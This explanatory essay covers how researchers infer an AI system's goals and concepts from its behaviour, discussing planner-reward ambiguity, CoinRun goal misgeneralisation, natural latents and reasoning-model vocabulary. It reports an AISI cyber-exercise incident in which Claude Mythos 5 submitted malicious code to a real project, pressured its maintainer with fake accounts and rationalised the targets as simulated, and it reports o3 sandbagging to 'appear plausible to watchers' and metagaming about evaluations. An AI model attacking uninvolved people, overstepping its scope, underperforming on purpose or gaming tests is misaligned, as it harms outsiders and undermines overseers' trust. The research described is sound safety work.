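In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that an observer can't learn both the behavioural model and the reward from an agent's behaviour, even with a preference for simple explanations. They call the way an agent turns a reward function into a policy its *planner*. In their setup, the observer knows the whole policy π, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, and has to find a planner *p* and a reward R such that *p*(R) = π.

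Take a chess program that usually wins. All of these pairs produce exactly its moves:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| *p*: picks moves that look good for its reward | R: 1 for winning |
| −*p*: picks moves that look bad for its reward | −R: −1 for winning |
| Perfect: always maximises its reward | R_π: 1 for making the move π makes, 0 for any other |
| Perverse: always minimises its reward | −R_π: −1 for making the move π makes, 0 for any other |
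| Fixed: makes π's moves whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

The bottom three are *degenerate*. They fit any policy, so we learn nothing about this one from them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that they can't be much more complicated than the sensible pair at the top. Running a planner on a reward produces π, so any pair that fits contains a full description of π. A degenerate pair needs only that description and a short fixed instruction, which puts it within a fixed length of the simplest possible pair. The sensible pair may well be longer, because it also has to separate what the agent wants from where it goes wrong. The mirror image, −*p* with −R, adds only two minus signs.

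The five pairs make the same predictions as long as nobody alters the program, and in that case an overseer could ignore the difference between them. Their predictions differ when someone changes how the program chooses. Given a faster computer, a program that wants to win should win more, while one that only wants to make π's moves should play as before. The mirror image would also win more, because it would get better at finding the moves that are worst for its own goal. This pair is a problem mainly for someone who wants to give the agent what it wants, as a machine that serves people must.

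Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer has to add assumptions that behaviour doesn't supply, such as that regret usually indicates a mistake. Lewis's and Grandy's principles are assumptions of this kind. A critic can also point out that "within a fixed length" allows a gap that may be large in a real case, so the theorem doesn't make simplicity useless as a clue.

A more practical reply is to learn the planner from tasks where the goal is already known. In 2019 Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, but met what Skalse and Abate call significant practical challenges. For a language model, researchers could set thousands of tasks with stated goals, record its mistakes, and use them to interpret behaviour whose goal they don't know. This works only if the model makes the same sorts of mistakes when pursuing a goal of its own. Looking inside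 the network helps too. If researchers find that the chess program compares its chances of winning after different moves, the degenerate pairs become very hard to believe.

### How far past conduct reaches

An AI's past behaviour may not be enough to predict its next choice, even when the observer knows its goal. Bellot and colleagues calculate how much uncertainty remains for their medical AI, which must choose between treatments A and B for patients when a second drug holds their blood pressure at a fixed level.

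In the old data, 40 per cent of patients already had that blood pressure, and their recovery rate was 100 per cent on B and 50 per cent on A. For the other 60 per cent, the data don't show how either treatment would work at the new pressure. Across all patients, the recovery rate at the new pressure could therefore be between 40 and 100 per cent on B, and between 20 and 80 per cent on A. The AI might believe that B is anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than A to 80 points better, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

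If 90 per cent of the old patients had shared that blood pressure, with the same results, B would work for at least 90 per cent and A for at most 55 per cent. A competent AI would then choose B under every internal model that fits the data. Bellot and colleagues prove that when their inequality fails to exclude an action, some model that fits all the observations makes that action the best choice, so no further analysis of the same data could exclude it. They also prove that nobody can infer from behaviour alone how harmful or fair an AI believes its decisions are.

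Those are limits in principle. Starace and Soule (2026), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, measured how well inference works when the right answer is known. They had Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, play characters moving through a grid of rooms. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine "belief systems", which were moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons that combine good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic. The researchers then trained neural networks to identify each character's motivation and belief system from records of 10,338 episodes, about 1.2 million steps in total.

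The networks identified the motivation 98 to 100 per cent of the time, but the best of them identified the moral outlook only 34 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent for guessing. They recovered 1.95 of the 2 bits of information needed to specify a motivation, but only 0.52 of the 3.17 bits needed to specify an outlook. Starace and Soule had redesigned the rooms to bring out moral differences, raising the share of rooms that tested values from 30 to 81 per cent. They think the gap arises because a character who wants speed takes fewer steps in nearly every room, whereas one who helps a stranger might be kind or might expect a favour in return.

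Some of the gap may arise because Llama didn't always play its characters faithfully. One character labelled chaotic evil was offered power over helpless prisoners but reported the abuse to the authorities, which Starace and Soule attribute to Llama's safety training. No observer could infer an evil outlook from that behaviour, because the outlook didn't produce it. The networks also chose from a list that contained the right answer, and did worse on characters played by other language models. Inferring an unlisted goal from an unfamiliar system should therefore be harder than the 98 per cent figure suggests.

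### Moving the coin

If two goals would lead to the same actions in the situations observed, more data from similar situations won't tell them apart. Field linguists deal with a similar problem by constructing a *minimal pair*, two cases that differ in only one respect, such as two leaves and then three leaves.

The best-known minimal pair for an AI system's goal comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left, avoids obstacles and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it with the coin elsewhere. The agent often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It still dodged obstacles skilfully, so lack of skill couldn't explain the missed coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places in even a small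 share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

Another agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it mostly went for the gem, so colour had mattered more than shape. These agents were small networks, each trained on one game, and today's language models are very different, but the same method applies to them.

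Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an experimenter who can freely rearrange which actions lead where needs only a small number of experiments to recover an agent's reward function, except for differences that never affect a choice. This assumes that the agent understands each arrangement and chooses perfectly. The number of experiments grows with the logarithm of the precision required. Ramsey's wagers illustrate why. If an agent values water at 0, coffee at 1 and tea somewhere in between, an experimenter can offer it a choice between tea and a gamble with equal chances of coffee and water. The agent's choice shows whether it values tea at more or less than 0.5. Each further wager halves the remaining range, so ten choices fix the value to within about a thousandth. Experimenters can usually choose only from a limited set of environments. Amin and Singh proved that, in this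 case, always picking the most informative remaining environment is close to the best possible plan.

Choosing the most informative test takes a short calculation. Suppose the CoinRun agent's goal is to get the coin, to go right, or to reach the wall that ends each level, with prior probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 per cent. Suppose also that it heads in the direction its goal requires 95 per cent of the time. An ordinary level gives no information about the goal, because all three goals lead the agent right. Putting the coin to the left of the start gives an expected 0.69 bits of information. Putting the wall to the left instead, with the coin still on the right, gives 0.49 bits, so the tester moves the coin first.

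| | Wants the coin | Wants to go right | Wants the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Coin on the left, agent runs right | 7% | 46% | 46% |
| Wall on the left, agent runs left | 1% | 5% | 94% |

The middle row is calculated by multiplying 60 by 0.05 and each 20 by 0.95, which gives 3, 19 and 19, then dividing each result by their total, 41. The bottom row repeats this step. Two well-chosen levels can separate goals that a million ordinary levels couldn't. The tester should still repeat the test in levels that look different, because a network may make the same odd mistake whenever it sees the same picture.

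### Replaying an attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, unexpectedly needed such a test after an exercise it ran in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. AISI had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

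Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It might avoid hurting people but have wrongly believed there was nobody to hurt, or it might pursue the flag regardless of who gets hurt. As with the two robots and the glass, the action resulted from a belief combined with a goal.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to separate the two by changing the information the model had. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and removed misleading wording, changing "personas" to "people". They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the model was on the live public internet, that the maintainers were not authorised targets, and that an attack would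 have consequences for real people.

They let the model continue its task from each edited summary, while a simulator with no internet access supplied the responses of websites and programs. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer and the rules, so that they could compare its judgement with its conduct given the same information. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

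With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked, or prepared to attack, in every run, including all 25 with 16 clarifications. It mostly stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, and even then it attacked in three of 25 runs.

This is strong evidence against the innocent explanation that the model attacked only because it had a false belief about the maintainer. If that were true, correcting the belief should have stopped the attack. The result also shows why asking a model about its goals is a poor substitute for testing them. Mythos 5 could apply the concept of a real, uninvolved person when asked, but the concept had little effect on its choices during the task.

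However, the model's belief during the attack may have differed from its answer to the first question. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues repeated their questions after every turn. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, though nothing it had found justified this. Another model, asked to assess the evidence, judged that it counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and supported a link in one.

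Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons when asked whether the maintainer was real. In about 90 per cent of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes argued that the exercise must be solvable, so the only way it had found to get in must be the intended one. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably aimed at completing the task, but concede that the motive is hard to establish.

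This is a practical case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Errors that always favour the task could come from the planner, if it habitually takes things for simulations, or from the goal. Another minimal pair could help separate these explanations, using a task that the model can complete only if the maintainer is real, such as getting an outside programmer to confirm a fault. If the model then found bad reasons to think the maintainer was real, its errors would still be favouring the task, even though it was no longer taking things for simulations.

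Most of the edited summaries changed several things at once, so the replays are not strict minimal pairs either. The instruction not to attack has the same problem. Mythos 5 may give more weight to orders than to harm, or it may have missed the clarifications scattered through a long summary but noticed the instruction because it had its own section and heading. Testing an equally prominent section that described the harm without forbidding anything would help distinguish these explanations.

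Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked even when they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between what models said and what they did was clear only for three Claude models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same type. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the others in 8 per cent or fewer. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mostly citing practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack was harmful or out of scope. The two models behaved similarly in these scenarios, but GPT-5.5 might attempt delivery if the obstacles were removed. The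 low rates of the newest Claude models are also hard to interpret, because those models more often suspected that they were in an alignment test.

### When the tester lacks the concept

Langosco and colleagues could move the coin because they had thought of both "coin" and "right" as possible goals. AISI's researchers knew the difference between a real maintainer and a staged one. A tester who lacks the concept a system is using can't deliberately build the pair of situations that would reveal it, just as Everett couldn't ask about "upriver" while he was looking for "left".

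Such a tester can still find out that the list is missing something. Suppose the tester puts the coin on the left in ten different levels, and the agent runs left in five and right in five. Each of the three goals in the table predicts the same direction every time, so each gives that sequence a probability of about one in four million. Choosing left or right with equal chance in each level would give it a probability of one in 1,024, about 4,000 times higher. Updating on the ten results wouldn't reveal that the list is inadequate, so the tester also has to check how well the three goals predicted them.

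People can also find a minimal pair without understanding it. Suppose the tidying robot rearranges one workbench but leaves another alone, and people see no relevant difference between them. A program can give the first bench half of the second one's details, check whether the robot's choice changes, and keep halving whichever set of details changes it. If a single detail is responsible, ten rounds will find it among 1,024. It might be a strip of shadow or the spacing of the screws. The search fails if several details matter only in combination, and it needs two cases that the system already treats differently.

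Even a successful search identifies only one detail that affects the robot's choice, without revealing the concept behind it. To learn what else the robot groups with that strip of shadow, the tester has to vary the shadow in many scenes and record where the choice flips. The results may predict the robot's behaviour well in similar scenes but fail in scenes of a different kind, and a tester who doesn't know what the robot is grouping can't tell which scenes those are. Starace and Soule's nine moral outlooks may have had a similar fault. They come from a game designed for people, and if Llama's behaviour varied along some other line, recording more play would have given only a more precise measurement of the wrong distinction.

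## How far an AI's concepts differ from ours

Moving the coin works as a test only if the tester has thought of the coin. The less an AI's ways of grouping things overlap with ours, the more often testers will lack the concept they need. Philosophers have argued from general principles about how much overlap to expect, and researchers have begun to measure it, mostly by comparing trained networks with each other.

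### Could an AI's concepts be wholly untranslatable?

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, attacked the idea that two peoples might have systems of categories so different that nobody could translate between them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Having a conceptual scheme goes with having a language, so two schemes differ only where translation fails.
2. A wholly alien scheme would therefore be an untranslatable language that still fits the world, or fits experience.
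3. Sentences that fit all the possible evidence are simply true sentences.
4. We can't make sense of truth in another language apart from translating it into ours.

If so, "largely true but untranslatable" describes nothing we can understand.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Davidson bases it on Tarski's requirement that a theory of truth for German, written in English, pair each German sentence with its English translation. But *In defence of untranslatability* (Sankey, 1990) points out that understanding a language doesn't require translating it. Children learn a first language with nothing to translate it into, and adults can learn a second by immersion. Someone might learn an untranslatable language in the same way, and then know when its sentences were true.

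Davidson also accepted that translation can fail in places. One language may have a word with no equivalent in another, and we can describe the gap because we can translate most of the language around it. Sankey's example is "dephlogisticated air", a term from an abandoned theory of burning. Modern chemistry has no equivalent, but chemists who used the term were sometimes talking about oxygen.

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that AI systems could have contents we can't express. They imagine that people in some community are dying younger, and that a data-mining system searches medical records, weather, traffic and much else for the cause. The system finds a factor and lists some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high air pressure as instances of it. We may have no word or phrase that covers that group.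 Davidson could accept this case, since we know what the birds and patients are and that the system is sorting things into a category.

Another of Cappelen and Dever's examples does conflict with Davidson's argument. A map-making AI keeps redesigning its maps until they no longer pick out things and describe them, and we can't recognise them as maps. Davidson would say we have no reason to call them meaningful. Cappelen and Dever answer that we might recognise an activity as intelligent without having categories to match it, and that an AI might lack the beliefs and desires Davidson's method needs. Davidson's first premise also limits his argument to creatures with a language, so it doesn't cover a chess program that uses no language but groups positions in ways we can't describe.

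If a model was trained on human writing, we can very likely translate at least some of its concepts into ours. We may be unable to translate others, and Davidson's argument doesn't rule that out.

### A goal in an outdated model of the world

An AI's concepts may also change as it learns. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces its model of physics with a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, and perhaps don't appear at all. Its goal no longer refers to anything in its model. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

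He proposes translating the goal. Suppose U gives a value to each state in the old model, and φ maps each state in the new model to the old state it most resembles, or to several old states with probabilities. The agent can then value a new state *s* at U(φ(*s*)), averaging over any probabilities. To find φ, a program looks for a pair of mappings, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict an action's effect there, translate the result back, and get what the new model predicts. The two models should also agree about what the agent will sense.

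De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks its corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five squares. The best mapping from ten runs was:

| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |

The agent still wants the right-hand end, as it should. But suppose its programmer had sent it to old square 3 because a charger stood two steps from the left end. The same mapping gives new square 4 a value of 1 and new square 3, where the charger is, only about 0.5, so the agent would wait next to the charger instead of at it. Comparing the two models more carefully wouldn't help, because neither includes the charger.

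De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. The method also wouldn't apply directly to current language models, because they don't store their goals as a separate table of values. Interpreters of these models still face a similar difficulty, since a correct reading of a system's goal could become wrong once the system learned more, unless the system kept the concepts in that goal.

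### Concepts that survive translation

John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* gives a reason to expect an AI to share many of our concepts. The hypothesis is that very different minds in the same world will arrive at roughly the same concepts, because there are only a few good ways to summarize that world. For example, someone who wants to predict the state of the gas at the far end of a tank from the gas at the near end needs its temperature, not the position of each molecule.

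Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a precise result of this kind. Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains them with a *latent*, a variable that the agent infers rather than observes. Alice's latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: for anyone who knows the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

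Suppose Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, and both their latents satisfy mediation. Then Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof starts from the fact that Bob's latent captures everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. If Alice can work out her latent from either part alone, it belongs to what they have in common, so Bob's latent must contain it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ share no further information once X₁ is known. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if she can work it out from X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so she must be able to work it out from X₂ as well.

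The theorem tolerates small errors. For example, suppose a coin of unknown bias is flipped in two batches of 1,000. Someone who sees only the second batch can nearly always tell whether heads or tails came up more often in the first, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty remaining on average. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows only the bias will have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

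The theorem guarantees that if one of our concepts is natural, an AI that explains the same observations has it somewhere in its model. Inferring the AI's goals may require the reverse, that we have an equivalent for each concept in them, and we may not have one if the concept isn't natural. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, whereas an AI we worry about may predict better than we do. Finally, natural latents don't always exist. Wentworth and Lorell's examples include temperature and the bias of a die, but the theorem doesn't establish whether "harm" and "tidy" are natural latents too.

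### Do trained networks converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are approaching a single statistical model of reality. To look for this convergence, they compared vision and language models using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they listed the other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly. For its caption, they listed the other captions that a language model represented most similarly, then counted how many of the listed pictures had their captions on the second list. The overlap with vision models was greater for better language models. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks also represented pictures more similarly to one another.

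*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming". But in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that much of it depends on how researchers measure similarity, because scores can rise without any real similarity. Networks that use longer lists of numbers score higher on some measures by chance. Networks with more layers can also score higher when researchers report only the best match between layers, because there are more pairs to choose from.

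Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions to measure the score that chance alone would produce, then counted only the agreement above it. The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares the overall pattern of similarities, but stayed near 0.85 on the neighbour lists. They concluded that models increasingly agree about which things are near each other, but not about how near.

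In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt even that vision and language models agree about neighbours. The original test used only 1,024 pictures, so a picture's ten nearest neighbours might be only loosely related to it. When Koepke and colleagues searched among 15 million items, the overlap between the vision model's and the language model's lists of neighbours fell from 13.5 to 0.8 per cent. Pairs of models of the same type, such as two language models, still shared 35 to 62 per cent. Given a photograph of a car, for example, a vision model may pick cars in the same pose, while a language model picks captions about the same make.

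When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of items as neighbours, agreement between the models held steady regardless of the number of items. The models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Longer captions improved agreement somewhat, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words.

A third analysis restores part of the original claim. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found the shortest set of links that joins all the items in each model. This set depends on the layout as a whole. The links were also more alike among more capable models. When the researchers required the links to match in length as well, the similarity weakened and the trend flattened.

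Even perfect agreement between models would not show what their representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that without an account of what determines their content, we risk mistaking a spurious correlation for a representation. For example, two networks trained on similar photographs might agree because both group them by watermark. These tests also mostly compare models with each other, so they provide only indirect evidence about human concepts.

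### Matching two spaces without a dictionary

If two systems arrange their concepts alike, an interpreter could use the arrangement to translate between them. Suppose the English word "cat" is at a distance of 1 from "dog" and 5.5 from "car", and "dog" is 5 from "car". In an unknown language, word A is 1 from B and 5.5 from C, and B is 5 from C. Only one matching preserves all the distances, with A as "cat", B as "dog" and C as "car". If "cat" and "dog" were equally far from "car", the distances would not show whether A meant "cat" or "dog".

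In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2018), Alexis Conneau and colleagues matched whole vocabularies across languages. They gave each word an *embedding*, a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it in ordinary text, and looked for a rotation that would align the English embeddings with the Spanish ones. One network adjusted the rotation while another was trained to distinguish rotated English embeddings from Spanish ones. Once the second network could barely tell them apart, the researchers built a provisional dictionary from pairs of words that were each other's nearest neighbours and used it to refine the rotation.

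Without a dictionary, the method's first choice of Spanish translation was right for 81.7 per cent of test words. A similar method that started from a dictionary of 5,000 words got 81.4 per cent. For English and Chinese, the figures were 32.5 per cent without a dictionary and 42.7 per cent with one.

In 2018 Anders Søgaard, Sebastian Ruder and Ivan Vulić found that the method got almost nothing right on English–Estonian and English–Finnish. Giving it the words that the two languages spell identically raised its score to around 30 per cent, so the arrangements had something in common, but not enough for the method to start its search without help. It also failed on English and Spanish when their embeddings came from different kinds of text or different learning algorithms. Later that year Mikel Artetxe and colleagues used a more robust search and got about a third of English–Finnish words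 right. Still, an AI and a person differ in what they learn from and how they learn, so these failures are a reason not to expect that a rotation will map machine concepts onto human ones.

Translation between two text models works much better. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a program, vec2vec, to convert one model's embeddings of whole passages into another's, using no passage embedded by both models. For one pair of models, they converted a passage's embedding and looked for the closest match among 8,192 candidates. The right passage came first 99 per cent of the time, with an average rank of 1.19. Without conversion, its average rank was about 4,169, no better than chance.

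An older matching technique in the same test produced embeddings that were fairly similar to the right ones. Their average similarity was 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.80 for vec2vec. But the older technique almost never ranked the right passage first. A translation of an AI's concepts could likewise look close on average and still pick out the wrong thing nearly every time.

### What AlphaZero could teach grandmasters

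Text models all learn from people. Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing itself, with no human games, so it is a better test of which concepts a system develops on its own. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in 2022 that they could read many human chess concepts from its activations, including king safety. This is evidence that AI and human concepts converge, though only in chess, a narrow domain whose rules are the same for the program and for people.

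In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares possible continuations. The researchers recorded its activations along the continuation it preferred and along worse ones, then searched for simple patterns that separated the two, treating each pattern as a candidate concept.

Researchers studying AlphaZero kept a candidate concept only if it was teachable and new. To test whether it was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet use the concept, trained it on positions that illustrated the concept, and checked whether its play improved in other positions of the same kind. To test whether the concept was new, they checked whether it fitted AlphaZero's games better than those of strong human players.

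Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four scored higher on the new puzzles, by 6 to 42 percentage points, though nobody had named or defined the concepts for them.

The study had four players and no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The filter for teachability also removed most of the candidate concepts, so the study can't show that people could learn AlphaZero's concepts in general. But it does suggest that people can learn some machine concepts that are missing from human chess, which fits Sankey's view that people can learn a language they can't translate.

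### New words for machine concepts

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people should coin words for such concepts. A good new word would be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. It would also keep people from assuming they already understand it, as they might with an existing word, whose meaning for a model can shift during training.

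Cappelen and Dever describe a problem with coining a word for an AI system's concept. We could easily define "gloobish" as "having whatever feature makes the system's red light flash", but we would learn nothing from the definition. For the word to express the system's concept, we would have to stand in the right relation to the system, and it is unclear what that relation is. They also describe a more modest approach, *bridging*, in which we look for a concept of our own that is similar to the system's or plays a similar role.

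Hewitt and colleagues added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents it. The training examples all shared one property, such as being short, flattering or wrong. Afterwards, prompts containing the word produced answers with that property.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked models what the new words meant, then tested each explanation by putting it in a prompt in place of the word and checking whether it had the same effect. Some explanations worked although no person would have understood them. For a word trained on one-sentence answers, Google's Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym, a use that no dictionary records. Asking for "a lack answer" did make answers shorter, even from a different Google model.

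Most of these new words stood for properties the researchers could already describe. The experiments show that people can attach a word to a concept inside a model. Finding a concept that people lack is a separate task that requires examples, which Schut and colleagues could get only by searching AlphaZero's activations.

### When a small mismatch matters

Overall, the evidence suggests that AI systems often share our broad categories but differ from us, and from one another, in the finer ones. This much overlap would usually be enough for describing things, but it may not be enough for a goal, because a system with a goal seeks out particular cases instead of dealing with whichever ones arise.

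Suppose a table allows 1,000 arrangements, of which 50 are tidy by our standards. A robot's concept of tidiness covers those 50 and ten useless ones. If the robot only labeled arrangements as tidy or untidy, it would be right about 990 of the 1,000. If it arranged the table by picking at random from those it counts as tidy, it would leave the table useless one time in six. If the useless arrangements took less effort, it might choose one every time.

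An unfamiliar concept matters more to someone inferring an AI's goal when it is part of the goal itself, or part of a limit on how the system may pursue it, than when it only helps the system reach a familiar goal. AlphaZero, for example, aimed to win at chess because its programmers had rewarded it for winning. It used strange concepts to do so, but an observer who couldn't follow its plans could still have told that they were meant to win the game.

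Some goals also depend on finer distinctions than others. Whether a patient freely agreed to a treatment is a much finer distinction than whether the patient is alive, and the tests with pictures and captions give less reason to expect that a machine will draw it where we do. Random examples are a poor check on this. People learn more by judging the cases the system rates highest, since those are the ones it will try to bring about.

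## Reading the altered vocabulary of reasoning models

In the chains of thought they write before answering, some AI systems use English words in ways nobody taught them. Much like field linguists, researchers who read these texts can see the words and question the system, but they have no dictionary of what the words mean there.

The altered vocabulary probably comes from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which uses automatic checks of the final answer. The reward ignores the reasoning, so nothing holds that text to ordinary English. Developers could penalise odd wording, but that would put pressure on the text, and according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a chain of thought is a guide to a model's goals only if training has put no such pressure on it.

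### Words that stand out

The best-documented case is OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, read o3's chains of thought while checking whether it would hide things from people. Some of the text is clipped but clear. In one passage, o3 plans to make poor predictions on purpose and says it wants to "appear plausible to watchers". Elsewhere the text breaks down into strings such as "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow". These strings also include "disclaim" and "marinade", and some words recur ten times or more.

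The full study, by Schoen and colleagues (2025), found the oddest words by comparing how often o3 used each word with how often it occurs in ordinary web text. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reports that o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as it occurs on the web when working on science questions, and 6,943 times as often in tests of whether o3 behaves as its developers intend. If "marinade" is one word in a million on the web, o3 used it about once every 120 words on the science questions.

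If a model used strange words to hide its thoughts, we would expect it to use them most where people are likely to be checking. 1a3orn points out that "marinade" was slightly rarer in the behaviour tests than on the science questions, which is evidence against concealment, at least for this word.

Counting words finds those that are rare in ordinary English, but it is much worse at catching common words that have acquired a new use, such as "scoreboard", which few readers would stop to look up.

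### "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "Redwood"

A follow-up from OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), looked for such words. In tabletop games, *metagaming* means using knowledge from outside the story, as when a player searches a room because the game master chose to describe it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the term for a model's reasoning about how someone will score or supervise its work, when that reasoning goes beyond anything in the scenario.

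Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied versions of o3 saved during its capabilities training, before any safety training, in five test scenarios. In one, the model keeps the records of a water treatment plant and can falsify readings that are over the limit. They recorded whether each use of "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" referred to something inside the story or outside it. The model rarely used these words early in training. Later it used them more often, and more of the uses referred to whatever was supervising or grading the model, outside the story. A linguist would call this distributional evidence, meaning evidence from the contexts in which a word appears. In a game, "scoreboard" could mean the game's own tally, but a water plant has no scoreboard, so the word must refer to something else there. They needed extensive manual review to spot these terms, whereas "disclaim"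 and "illusions" had been easy to notice.

"Redwood" is harder to interpret. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and o3 mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" across the five scenarios. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, had noticed that the later model GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test correctly but attributed it to Redwood Research. o3 applied the word to almost anything connected with deception, evaluation or AI safety, so what looks like a mistake about who ran the test may be a true belief expressed with a broader meaning of "Redwood", as with Davidson's speaker and her "blue" emeralds. The range of uses favours the broader meaning, though a model that believed Redwood ran every test would write much the same. One way to distinguish the two explanations would be to tell the model that OpenAI wrote the test and see whether it still reasons about "Redwood".

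The model also used "evaluation" and "training" somewhat interchangeably, which made it hard to tell even whether it thought it was in a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya adjusted its activations along the difference between "evaluation" and "deployment" (real use). If the model's choices depended on that distinction, pushing one way should have improved its behaviour and pushing the other way worsened it. Instead, the effects varied from test to test, and in some cases pushing in either direction removed the bad behaviour. They concluded that this was not the right concept, at least for this model. Its choices seem to have depended on something other than whether a scenario was real, which was what the testers cared about. Everett had the same trouble when he asked the Pirahã for their word for "left".

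### What o3 was aiming at

The model's capability training included no alignment tests, but over that training the share of alignment tests in which it explicitly said it was in one rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. It never said this in capability tests, though metagaming in the broader sense increased there too. In the water-plant scenario, metagaming rose while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the model wasn't simply writing more.

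The most informative experiment reversed an incentive. The model answered questions in what it knew was an evaluation. In the original version, it learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, while in the reversed version, scoring below that threshold would block it. During training, the model's reasoning about being evaluated increased only in the original version. Both versions announced the evaluation, so an improved ability to notice tests can't alone explain the increase. A natural explanation is that the model thought about the evaluation when a decision depended on it. In the reversed version, correct answers both completed the task and kept the model in use, so it had little to deliberate about.

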